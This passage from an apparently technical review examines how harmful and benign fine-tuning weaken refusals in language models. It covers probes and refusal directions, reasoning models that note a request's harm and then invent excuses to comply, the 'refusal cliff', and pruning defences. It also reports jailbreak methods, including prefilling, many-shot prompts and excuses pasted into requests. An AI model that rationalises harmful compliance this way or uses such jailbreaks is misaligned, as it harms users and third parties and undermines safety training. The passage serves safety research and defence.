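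One analysis by Tian and colleagues does resemble a fixed probe. In each original model, they selected between 1,498 and 4,524 neurons whose activity best indicated a harmful request, then tracked the same neurons through fine-tuning. Between 43.7 and 55.2 percent of them became less active. Tian and colleagues describe this as extensive suppression, but random changes would also lower the activity of about half the neurons. The percentages also don't measure how much the activity changed, so they are weak evidence that the signal shrank.

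These models may not have stopped refusing altogether. The five original models fully refused 4.34 percent of XSTest's harmless requests on average, and after harmful fine-tuning they refused 58.95 percent, even though they answered nearly all the harmful cybersecurity requests. A language model classified the replies, so the 58.95 percent figure is worth checking by hand. If it is right, the models could still refuse after the training, but their refusals no longer tracked harm.

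### Refusals that turn into answers

A refusal can also fail after it has begun. Tian and colleagues separately trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 300 examples of harmful code and gave it 110 HarmBench requests. This version still had at least a 0.3 probability of opening with a refusal on every request.

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Replies that turned harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
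| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 (75 percent) began to refuse and then produced harmful content. A stronger tendency to open with a refusal helped only a little. This result comes from one model and one training set, and it differs from the main experiment, in which refusal openings almost disappeared. Harmful fine-tuning can apparently either remove the opening of a refusal or keep it and change what follows.

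Leong and colleagues found something similar when they had each fine-tuned copy of Llama 2 continue from the first words of the original model's refusals. Even after 50 tokens of refusal, the copies produced unsafe replies about half as often as they did without that opening. A system prompt asking for safe behaviour helped only slightly.

The obedient-assistant copy was worse at completing refusals than the copy trained on harmful examples, although the fixed probe worked better on it. This suggests that the probe does not measure everything refusal depends on. The rule $a \times s > b$ is also incomplete here, because it describes a single decision before the reply starts, and these models could still switch from refusing to answering many words later.

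### How far the direction turned

Tian and colleagues also measured how far harmful fine-tuning rotated the harmfulness direction, which may explain why the fixed and refitted probes gave different results. The angle between the directions before and after fine-tuning averaged 54.4 degrees over their five models. It was 69 degrees for Llama-3.1-8B and 72 for Llama-3.2-3B, two of the models whose refitted probes stayed above 0.97. Evidently the direction can turn a long way while harmful and harmless requests remain easy to separate.

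Suppose the new difference between the average harmful and average harmless states has length $D$ and lies at an angle $\theta$ to the old direction. A fixed probe that uses the old direction measures only the part of the difference that lies along it:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{fixed}} = D\cos\theta$$

The cosine of 54.4 degrees is about 0.58, so the fixed probe picks up about 58 percent of the signal. A refitted probe uses the new direction and picks up all of it. At 69 and 72 degrees, the fixed probe would pick up 36 and 31 percent.

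A smaller gap also lowers the AUC, by an amount that depends on how much the scores vary within each group. If the hidden states in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, then

$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{D\cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting the refitted AUC to 0.97 gives the following values for a fixed probe.

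| Angle | Share of the signal left | AUC of the fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 0.97 |
| 54.4° | 58% | 0.86 |
| 69° | 36% | 0.75 |
| 72° | 31% | 0.72 |

These values are only illustrative, because real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. Their size is realistic, though, since the fixed probes of Lee and colleagues, on different models, had AUCs between 0.750 and 0.995.

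The two results can both be right. Training on harmful examples may have rotated the direction in Llama 2's upper layers. A fixed probe would then do badly there, while a refitted one might still have done well. Neither study tested this possibility, because Leong and colleagues did not refit their probe after training, and Tian and colleagues did not apply the original models' probes to the fine-tuned ones. Tian and colleagues also do not report the layer or token at which they measured the angle, and they did not study Llama 2.

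Rotation is not the only change that could defeat a fixed probe. Each kind of change would leave a different pattern:

| Change in the hidden states | AUC of a fixed probe | Accuracy at the old threshold | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direction turns | Falls | Usually falls | Stays high |
| Both groups shift together along the direction | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| The two groups move closer together | Falls | Usually falls | Falls |

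The results from Tian and colleagues are evidence against the last row for their models, but the upper layers of Llama 2 may have lost information about harm. The studies also differ in the age of the models, the number of training examples (10 versus 300), the topics of the requests and the type of probe (a difference of averages versus a logistic probe). Refitting a probe on Leong and colleagues' model would show whether the information was still there.

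The angle also leaves out the length of the difference. If fine-tuning turned the direction by 54.4 degrees but made the difference 1.7 times as long, the fixed probe's gap would be as large as before. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracks both quantities for the refusal direction as a model goes through several rounds of training. It also removes each version's own refusal direction and measures the effect:

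$$\Delta\text{Refusal} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate after removal}}{\text{refusal rate before removal}}$$

If removing the direction cuts refusals from 80 to 20 percent, the proportional drop is 0.75. Unlike an angle, this measure tests whether refusals still depend on the direction. It is unreliable for a model that refuses almost nothing, because it divides by the refusal rate before removal.

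Some of the measured rotation could be estimation error, since Tian and colleagues computed each direction from just 48 harmful and 48 harmless requests. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large such errors can be. It recomputed its refusal directions on resampled requests, and the cosine similarities mostly stayed above 0.9 (angles below 26 degrees), but they fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 (about 37 to 46 degrees) in some layers of Qwen3-8B.

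Tian and colleagues' own defence, which rehearses refusals during the harmful fine-tuning, provides a better comparison. The direction turned by an average of 20.4 degrees in the defended models and 54.4 degrees in the undefended ones. The researchers used the same number of requests for both, so estimation error alone probably doesn't explain the larger turn.

### Harm or refusal at the last prompt token

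Both studies probed the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that requests group mainly by whether the model refuses them. A trained probe can still separate harmful from harmless requests at that position when the model accepts both, because the grouping depends on the largest differences between hidden states and the probe can use a much smaller one.

Imagine hidden states with two numbers, where the first depends on the model's response and the second on harm:

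| Request | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (0, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Harmful | (0, 1) | (10, 1) |

The accepted harmful request is 1 away from the accepted harmless one and 10 away from the refused harmful one, so grouping by distance puts the accepted requests together. A probe that ignores the first number and thresholds the second at 0.5 still classifies all four requests correctly, so the difference can be small as long as it is consistent.

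In Tian and colleagues' fine-tuned models, almost no harmful request still leads to a refusal, so the refitted probes can't simply be separating refused requests from accepted ones. But they may still detect what is left of the tendency to refuse. A request with a 5 percent chance of refusal differs internally from one with almost no chance, and a probe may well detect that difference. Zhao and colleagues' steering result makes this a real possibility, because the difference they found at this token between two groups of accepted requests could still trigger refusals. An AUC above 0.97 therefore shows that information related to harm survived, but it might be about harm itself or about a weakened tendency to refuse. Refitting the probes at the last instruction token would help distinguish the two.

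The fixed probe on Llama 2 is just as ambiguous, because its direction comes from a model that still refused nearly all harmful requests. Leong and colleagues treat the conversion of harm into a refusal signal as part of recognising harm. They found that after training on harmful examples, the networks in about layers 18 to 23 suppressed refusal words. This range overlaps with the layers where the probe began to fail. The copy trained on harmful examples may therefore have kept the harm signal in its middle layers and lost mainly the refusal signal in later ones.

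The obedient-assistant copy gave equally harmful replies, yet the probe still worked in its upper layers, so this explanation may be incomplete. If the probe measures a refusal signal there, that signal can stay readable in a model that answers anyway. Chua and colleagues saw the same thing with PAIR jailbreaks, which succeeded while the refusal signal was active.

### Drift of the refusal direction under ordinary training

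The direction also rotates when the training data contain nothing harmful. Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 ordinary dialogues. At the final token, they tracked what they call the refusal direction, which Leong and colleagues used as a harmfulness direction.

The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first pass through the training data. In the two Llama models, it turned further in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, though it also turned strongly in the deepest layers.

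The pattern in Llama 2 fits the possible reconciliation, because if the direction rotates more in later layers, a fixed probe would be accurate in the middle layers and less accurate in later ones. However, the training data were very different, so this support is only indirect. Not all further training moves the direction this much. Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction already separates harmful from harmless requests in the base model it was trained from.

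Ordinary fine-tuning weakened refusals less evenly than harmful fine-tuning did. On Llama 2, the average harmfulness of replies to plain AdvBench requests rose from 1.03 to 2.02 on a scale of 1 to 5. When the request also told the model to begin by agreeing enthusiastically, the average rose from 1.05 to 4.49. Du and colleagues' models therefore still declined many plain requests, and harmfulness rose mostly under jailbreaks. Adding 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests raised the AdvBench average to 3.42.

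Du and colleagues suspect that the rotation is one cause of the lost refusals, and they tested this idea by limiting the rotation during training. Their method adds a penalty for changes in how far each hidden state extends along the original refusal direction. The table shows the average attack success rate, in percent, across six sets of requests, four of which were jailbreaks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Light penalty throughout | Strong penalty early on |
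|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 28.8 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 62.7 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

The penalty kept the refusal direction closer to its original position, and the attacks succeeded less often. This is better evidence than a correlation between rotation and lost refusals. But the penalty applied to every layer and every token of the training replies, so it may have helped partly by keeping the whole model closer to its original state. A control with an equally strong penalty along a random direction would show how much the refusal direction matters. The light penalty did little for Llama 3. The obedient-assistant version of Llama 2 lost its refusals while the original direction still worked, so rotation can't be necessary for losing refusals.

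### Fixed and re-estimated refusal geometry in one model

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, come closest to comparing fixed and refitted measurements directly. They describe refusal by a small set of directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues did. Their "anchored" analysis keeps the original model's directions and measures how strongly harmful requests activate them. Their "comparative" analysis finds the directions again after fine-tuning and measures how far the set has turned:

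$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\left\|B_0^{\top}B_t\right\|_*$$

Here $B_0$ and $B_t$ hold the $k$ directions before and after training. The expression in bars is the sum of the cosines of the angles between the two sets, so the drift is 1 minus the average cosine. A single direction that turns by 54.4 degrees would have a drift of about 0.42.

Asif and Amiri fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10 harmful examples. During training, harmful requests activated the original directions less and less, the newly estimated set of directions moved steadily away from the original one, and the attack success rate rose. In the anchored analysis, which keeps the original directions fixed, they report both the length of the hidden state's projection onto those directions and the cosine between the state and its projection. The cosine equals the projected length divided by the full length of the hidden state,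 so the declines in these two measures are closely related and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

Asif and Amiri conclude that fine-tuning displaces the internal structures behind refusal, and that generic forgetting does not adequately explain the loss of safety. Their defence, which penalises changes along the original refusal directions, gives this some support. When Llama-3.1-8B was fine-tuned on the same 10 examples with this defence, attack success rates were 2 percent or less on three test sets, compared with 69 to 75 percent after standard LoRA fine-tuning. However, as with Du and colleagues' method, penalising these changes may also have made it harder for the model to learn from the harmful examples at all.

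Their measurements show that, within the same model, the response along the old refusal directions is weaker and the new directions are rotated relative to the old ones. The reconciliation would predict both results for refusal. The question remains open for harm, because they did not test whether a refitted probe could still separate harmful from harmless requests.

The replies themselves suggest that some recognition remained. Asif and Amiri also scored whether a reply reflected awareness that the request was harmful or unsafe. After standard LoRA fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 70.5 percent of the AdvBench requests but scored 0.89 for awareness. If 0.89 is the share of the same replies that showed awareness, at least 59 percent of them both showed awareness and fulfilled the harmful request.

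## Models that state the harm and then comply

Asif and Amiri's fine-tuned Llama often acknowledged that a request was harmful and fulfilled it anyway. This is easier to study in reasoning models because they write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) examined models that had stopped refusing most harmful requests after further training on harmless maths, science and coding problems. The models often wrote that a request was illegal or unethical, then gave an excuse for answering it. When asked for a strategy to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request suggested this.

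### Excuses in the chain of thought

Yong and Bach gave nine reasoning models the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT test set, with 500 tokens for reasoning. The attack success rate was below 5 percent for the models' original versions and between 60 and 95 percent for the reasoning versions. The researchers then used GPT-5 to search the chains of thought for excuses and checked its results against 250 chains they had annotated by hand. Of the chains GPT-5 flagged, 93.9 percent contained an excuse, and it flagged 93.0 percent of the chains that had one.

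Excuses appeared in 20 to 60 percent of the successful attacks, depending on the model. GPT-5 found no excuse in the others, so excuses explain only part of the lost refusals. More than 85 percent of the cases with an excuse also included a correct statement that the request was harmful or illegal. The definition of an excuse favored a high figure, because GPT-5's instructions described it as something a model writes when it "clearly understands that the request is harmful". Chains without such a statement were therefore less likely to count.

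The models don't seem to have copied the excuses from their training data. One of them, s1.1-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on only 1,000 science problems and puzzles. Yong and Bach found none of the excuses' common phrases, such as "maybe the user", in those examples.

### Compliance and perceived harmfulness in s1.1-7B

Yong and Bach computed two directions from the original Qwen model to see what changes inside the model when it writes an excuse. They gave it 100 questions from XSTest under five pairs of opposing system prompts (instructions placed before the user's message). For the compliance direction, one prompt in each pair told the model to help with everything and the other told it to decline everything. For the perceived-harmfulness direction, they asked the model whether each question was safe or unsafe, and the system prompts specified which answer to give. Each direction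 is the difference between the average hidden states of the two sets of replies.

The score at layer $l$ measures how far a hidden state $h_l$ points along the direction $v_l$ for that layer:

$$\text{score}_l = \frac{h_l \cdot v_l}{\|V\|}$$

Here $V$ is the directions of all layers joined into a single vector, so every layer's score has the same divisor. To measure a sentence's effect, the researchers subtracted the score before it from the score after it and averaged the difference over the layers.

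The perceived-harmfulness comparison uses the same questions on both sides, which removes a weakness of directions computed from harmful and harmless requests. But the resulting direction may represent the verdict "unsafe" more than harm itself. It differs from the compliance direction, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. When the researchers asked the model whether a harmful request could cause harm, subtracting the perceived-harmfulness direction made it call the request safe, while subtracting the compliance direction made it decline to answer. Zhao and colleagues had found a similar separation in ordinary chat models.

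At the last prompt token, before any reasoning, harmful requests had strongly positive compliance scores in s1.1-7B and strongly negative ones in the original Qwen, so part of the change comes before the model writes anything. It is unclear whether s1.1-7B also registers the harm at that point, because the requests scored as safe with a harmfulness direction computed from reply tokens but as clearly harmful in both models with one computed from prompt tokens. During the chain of thought, perceived harmfulness fell at the same kind of sentence with either version.

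The main example is a request for help with a website that promotes white supremacy. s1.1-7B states in the sixth sentence of its chain of thought that promoting hate is illegal in many places, then suggests a mock website for educational purposes in the seventh. Later sentences raise the possibility that the user is curious, is writing a story, or is a student researching extremism. The final answer calls such a website illegal and unethical, then gives a step-by-step guide to a "mock" version. Yong and Bach report that compliance rose and perceived harmfulness fell at the sentences containing excuses. However, their interpretation of negative harmfulness scores is confusing, because they describe them as recognition of harm in this example but as a perception of safety elsewhere.

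### The 102 cases and the steering test

One chain of thought could be unusual, so Yong and Bach also studied 102 cases they had annotated by hand. At each excuse, they paused the model and had it rewrite the sentence until GPT-5 no longer classified it as an excuse. The earlier text stayed the same, so any difference in the scores must come from the sentence.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
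|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

The pattern held for all six kinds of excuse. Perceived harmfulness fell most when the excuse was an assumption of good intentions (−4.1) and least when it was speculation about legal exceptions (−1.9).

This is good evidence that excuses change both scores, but it doesn't show that they cause the model to comply, because the comparison covers only the hidden states. Counting refusals after the original and the rewritten sentences would have tested that. Another experiment provides some support for a causal effect. When the researchers added excuses from s1.1-7B to the user's request, the original Qwen model and models from other families answered requests that they would normally refuse. The excuses can evidently work as jailbreaks, much like the persuasive rewrites that lowered Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness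 score, though a model may treat a claim in the user's message differently from one in its own reasoning.

In the steering test, Yong and Bach let s1.1-7B write its excuse and then added the perceived-harmfulness direction at every layer as it continued. Without steering, about 90 percent of the answers outlined how to carry out the harmful request. Stronger steering produced more refusals. In the website example, the model went on to write that the user might be planning illegal activities and refused.

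Strengthening the harm signal was therefore enough to make the model refuse even after it had written an excuse, but subtracting the compliance direction also brought back refusals. In the rule $a \times s > b$, the excuse seems to lower $s$, the harm signal, and raise $b$, the readiness to answer, and reversing either change can restore the refusal. The steering test can't show which change mattered more.

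A model's readiness to comply seems to matter a good deal in whether its excuses lead to a harmful answer. Yong and Bach repeated the training of s1.1-7B with 50 added examples of safety reasoning, which reduced the attack success rate on StrongREJECT from 80.2 to 4.9 percent. About 37 percent of the retrained model's safe replies still followed a chain of thought containing an excuse. Its compliance scores were lower than those of s1.1-7B, so the excuses were apparently no longer enough to make it answer.

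### The refusal cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found that a refusal score rises early in the reasoning, stays high, and drops abruptly at the last few tokens before the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. The pattern is surprising if perceived harmfulness falls during the reasoning, since one might expect the tendency to refuse to fall with it.

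The score comes from a logistic probe that Yin and colleagues trained on last-layer hidden states at the final token of the template that closes the chain of thought. The refusal examples were harmful requests from AdvBench that the model had declined, and the non-refusal examples were harmless requests that it had answered. The probe was more than 95 percent accurate on held-out examples. The researchers then applied it to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, and rescaled the positions to run from 0 to 100 to compare chains of different lengths.

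The study covered about ten models from the Qwen, Llama, Phi and other families. Some had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and others by imitating a stronger model's reasoning. The cliff appeared in models that did badly on safety tests, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the reasoning of its R1 model. Safer models, such as Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff. In the unsafe models, the score before the drop was about as high as in safer models of the same family, and the drop was larger in deeper layers.

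Yin and colleagues traced the drop to certain attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention step. They passed each head's output at the cliff through the probe separately to see whether it raised or lowered the refusal score. Switching off about 3 percent of the heads that lowered the score reduced the attack success rate to below 10 percent. Before this change, the rate on JailbreakBench was 32.0 percent for the DeepSeek Llama model and 31.2 percent for the DeepSeek Qwen model. This shows that these heads help to produce compliance, although the researchers acknowledge that switching heads off can also damage other abilities.

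They also fine-tuned the models on the 700 examples with the largest gap between the high stretch and the final score. The attack success rate on JailbreakBench fell to 5.0 percent for the Llama model and 3.0 percent for the Qwen model. Yong and Bach achieved a similar result with 50 examples chosen at random, so a small repair set can work without being selected by this gap, though the models and tests were different.

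### Whether harm recognition falls before the end

The two studies seem to disagree about what happens during the reasoning, though their measurements differ in several ways. Yong and Bach conclude that the model comes to treat the request as less harmful, while Yin and colleagues conclude that it recognises the harm and keeps its intention to refuse until just before it answers.

| | Yong and Bach | Yin and colleagues |
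|---|---|---|
| Groups compared | Replies of "unsafe" and "safe" | Refused harmful and answered harmless requests |
| Where the measure comes from | The original Qwen model | The reasoning model itself |
| Layers | Average over all | Last layer |
| Positions read | The end of each sentence of reasoning | Every token, including the closing template |

Differences between the models can't be ruled out. Both studies tested the behaviour of the DeepSeek versions of Qwen and Llama, but Yong and Bach's internal measurements come mainly from s1.1-7B, which Yin and colleagues did not include. Running both measures on the same chains of thought would settle this.

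The positions of the excuses and the closing template may explain more. Excuses appear at different points in different chains, so averaging over many chains would smooth out the drops at these points. The closing template comes at the same place in every chain, so a drop there would stand out. Yong and Bach's sentence-by-sentence trace ends before the template, so they could have missed a cliff in s1.1-7B.

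A logistic probe could also hide a fall in perceived harmfulness, because it reports a probability, which hardly changes when the underlying score is high. If that score falls from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, and the curve still looks flat. Yong and Bach's score has no such ceiling. But they report how much the score changes, not how close it comes to the scores of harmless requests, so perceived harmfulness may fall when an excuse appears and still be high.

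A more serious problem is that the refusal score may not measure an intention to refuse. Like Arditi and colleagues' direction, the probe could represent either harm or refusal. During the reasoning, far from the token where Yin and colleagues trained it, the probe may respond mostly to the harmful subject. At the closing template, it may respond to the coming answer. The score would then be high during the reasoning and drop at the template in a model that complies but not in one that refuses, even if neither had a steady intention to refuse.

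Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) provide some support for this reading in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* They compared last-layer hidden states from reasoning chains that ended in refusal with those from chains that ended in compliance. The two groups were well separated at the first token of reasoning, much closer together through the middle, and further apart again at the end. If Yin and colleagues' models behave the same way, their score stays high in the middle of the reasoning, where hidden states are a poor guide to whether the model intends to refuse. The comparison is indirect, because Ri and colleagues' four main models include Phi-4-Reasoning and a Qwen3 model but none of the DeepSeek versions in which Yin and colleagues found the cliff.

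On this reading, the high stretch is evidence that something related to harm persists through the reasoning, which fits the probe results from models fine-tuned on harmful examples. It is weaker evidence that, until the last moment, the model intends to refuse. Yong and Bach's results fit this reading if excuses reduce the harm signal without removing it.

### When the model settles on an answer

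In both accounts, the model turns towards compliance during or after its reasoning, but Ri and colleagues found that the outcome is often predictable before the reasoning. They trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the first token in the chain of thought to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal, and its AUC was between 0.84 and 0.95. A control given only the first word performed close to chance, so the information was in the hidden state rather than the word itself. Probes on the prompt performed poorly until near its end, where their performance rose sharply.

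They also cut chains of thought short and sampled eight final answers from each. If a share $q$ of the answers are refusals, the variation is

$$4q(1-q)$$

which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. After the first 20 percent of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2. A split of 95 to 5 gives 0.19, so most of these openings led almost always to the same outcome.

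Ri and colleagues report results that challenge the idea that excuses cause compliance. They looked for places where the text switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, and sampled 100 answers before and after each switch. In about 74 percent of cases, at least 95 percent of the answers sampled before the switch already agreed with each other. An excuse in the middle of a chain of thought may therefore justify an outcome that was already nearly certain, even if it also changes the hidden states as Yong and Bach measured.

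The reasoning still matters for some requests. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) gave four reasoning models 1,946 prompts, sampling five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. Answers varied less within a chain than between chains, so the chain affected whether the model refused. The researchers then took 32 prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes and had the models continue from longer and longer openings of those chains. In the DeepSeek version of Llama, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with explicit safety training, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

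Small differences in how the reasoning began had large effects on compliance. For a request about identity theft, the DeepSeek Llama had an average compliance score of 0.98, on a scale from 0 to 1, when its reasoning began with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft". The score was 0.00 when the reasoning began by saying that "someone is asking me" how to do this. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 in the DeepSeek Qwen. Both openings name the same crime, so a failure to notice the subject is unlikely to explain the difference. They differ in whether they present it as a problem for the model to solve or as another person's request.

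There were exceptions, such as a problem-solving opening that mostly led to refusals in Llama. But the white-supremacy chain that Yong and Bach traced also opens with a task, with the model writing that it needs to "figure out how to create a website" of this sort. If s1.1-7B resembles the DeepSeek models, it may have been likely to comply before it mentioned the law or wrote its first excuse.

Experiments that vary the reasoning only partly support this. Yin and colleagues found that cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer shrank the cliff and increased refusals, so the later reasoning must have contributed to some of the compliance. Ri and colleagues found that turning reasoning on changed the usual outcome for at most 30 percent of prompts. It tended to increase compliance in three of their four models and reduce it in GPT-OSS-20B.

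A small experiment on medical models also found a gap between noticing harm and refusing. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) translates a model's internal state into short verbal "thoughts" as it reads and writes. Concern about safety appeared while the model was reading an unsafe clinical request, and it was equally present in six requests that the model went on to answer. Signs of an explicit refusal appeared mainly at the start of the reply, and they never appeared in those six cases. Six cases are too few to show how common this is, but they allow a comparison that Yin and colleagues' probe lacks, between harmful requests that the model refused and harmful requests that it answered.

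### Asking the model directly

A simpler test of recognition is to ask a model that has stopped refusing whether a request is harmful. Yong and Bach added a question to each StrongREJECT prompt asking whether the prompt was safe or unsafe. Their reasoning models answered "unsafe" for 95 to 99 percent of the prompts, including kinds of requests they usually fulfilled.

The test contained only harmful requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100 percent. Adding the harmless requests from XSTest would have made the test more informative. Asking whether a request is safe also changes the task, since a model can judge a request correctly when told to judge it but not use that judgment when told to carry it out. The result shows that these models can still classify plainly harmful requests, and their chains of thought show that they sometimes do so without being asked.

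These models lost their refusals through harmless training, and harmful training may give different results. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) come close to testing this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, but they had models judge themselves instead of requests. They fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Such training can make a model harmful well beyond trivia or code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They then trained the same models on correct answers or secure code to reverse the effect.

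The models rated themselves in four ways, such as choosing between "harmless" and "harmful" or giving a number. One was indirect, with the model answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, each standing for a trait. The table gives averages over the three model sizes, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful).

| Training | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
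| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong, then correct trivia answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Before any of this training, the replies averaged 0.07 and the self-ratings were also low. The harmfulness of the replies and the self-ratings then rose together. Both fell after the corrective training, but the trivia models' self-ratings fell much further than the harmfulness of their replies, so a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought those models safer than they were.

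A model that calls itself harmful when it behaves harmfully seems to have kept some of the ordinary meaning of the word. But the trivia models were trained to give wrong answers, so they might choose "harmful" over "harmless" just because the original model would have chosen "harmless". This simpler explanation fits the code models less well, since their training contained no wrong answers to factual questions, but their self-ratings also rose less. Vaugrante and colleagues did not examine hidden states, and they note that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

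Even an accurate self-rating would not show that a model can recognise a harmful request. A model could describe itself as harmful and still call a request for malware safe, or judge the request correctly while describing itself as harmless. Asking directly about a request would also be unreliable for models trained to give wrong answers, because they might recognise the harm and still give the wrong verdict.

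None of these studies compares ratings of the same requests before and after harmful fine-tuning. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) comes closest. It removes refusals in three models by deleting the refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues did. This cut refusals of harmful requests from 57.5 percent to zero in one of the models, OLMo. Refitted probes for moral content were perfectly accurate before and after the deletion in all three models. Probes can evidently still detect moral content when refusals disappear, but a probe's accuracy is not a rating given by the model, and deleting one direction is a much narrower change than fine-tuning.

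## Removing the ability to produce harmful answers while recognition survives

Most of the models discussed so far lost their refusals and went on answering. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, instead damaged models' ability to write harmful answers and checked whether the models still recognised harm. They pruned (set to zero) about 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of each model's weights, which would be 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. The pruned models produced much less harmful content, even under jailbreaks, but could usually still tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

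### Choosing the weights

The researchers began with 412 harmful requests from AdvBench. To get harmful answers, they used a copy of each model whose refusals they had removed. The loss for an answer is

$$L = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

which is small when the model gives the answer a high probability. Each weight $W$ then gets an importance score, which is the weight times the gradient of the loss:

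$$I(W) = W \times \frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-W$, so the loss changes by about $-I(W)$. For example, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 has a score of −0.1, so deleting it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer about 10 percent less probable. A single weight in a real model usually has a much smaller effect.

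The researchers averaged each weight's scores over all the examples and picked the weights with the most negative averages. Weights with positive scores suppress harmful answers, so deleting them would make the model more harmful.

Some of the weights that help a model write a guide to fraud presumably also help it write a cake recipe. To protect these shared weights, the researchers scored every weight again on 412 harmless instructions and answers. This time they ignored the sign of each score, because a large change to ordinary answers is unwelcome in either direction. They kept any weight that ranked high on this second list, even if it also ranked high on the first.

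The score treats each weight separately. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which applies a similar procedure to sycophancy, cautions that such an approximation can miss effects of deleting many weights together. But the score is only used to select weights, while the evidence comes from how the pruned model behaves. That behaviour depended on which weights were deleted. When Orgad and colleagues deleted the same number of random weights of similar size, neither harmfulness nor ordinary abilities changed. Deleting the next-ranked weights instead of the top ones reduced harmfulness less, especially under strong attacks.

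### Effects on four abilities

The researchers compared four abilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Both models refuse most harmful requests, so the researchers measured harmful answers under prefilling, a jailbreak that supplies the first words of a compliant reply and has the model continue. A classifier scored the answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. For detection, the models had to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For explanation, they had to say why a request was harmful, and a language model graded the explanation from 1 to 5.

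| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

Orgad and colleagues describe refusal, explanation and detection as largely preserved. This slightly overstates how well detection held up, since pruned Llama wrongly called almost a third of the harmless requests harmful. The average of the accuracies on harmful and harmless requests fell from 98.5 to 84 percent for Llama and from 99.5 to 89 percent for Qwen. Guessing would give 50 percent, so detection clearly survived, but with some damage. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by only 4 percentage points in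 each model.

Pruned models still gave harmful answers under some stronger attacks, so pruning impairs harmful generation but doesn't remove it. With refusals removed and prefilling added, pruned Llama scored 0.35 on a separate set of harmful requests, compared with 0.67 for the unpruned model. Qwen2.5-32B still scored 0.46 after pruning. Under another jailbreak, which fills the prompt with 256 examples of compliance, pruning lowered Llama's score only from 0.43 to 0.24.

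The effect carried over between kinds of harm. Removing weights chosen from malware examples, for instance, also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues infer that different kinds of harmful content share one mechanism. Zhao and colleagues, however, found that Qwen2's directions for recognising harm differ by category. Both can be true if a model recognises different harms in different ways but uses much the same weights to produce harmful content.

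The shared mechanism also seems to be involved in some harmless topics. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1 percent of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3 percent. Financial advice is close to topics that models learn to refuse, such as insider trading, so the deleted weights may be used for sensitive subjects in general.

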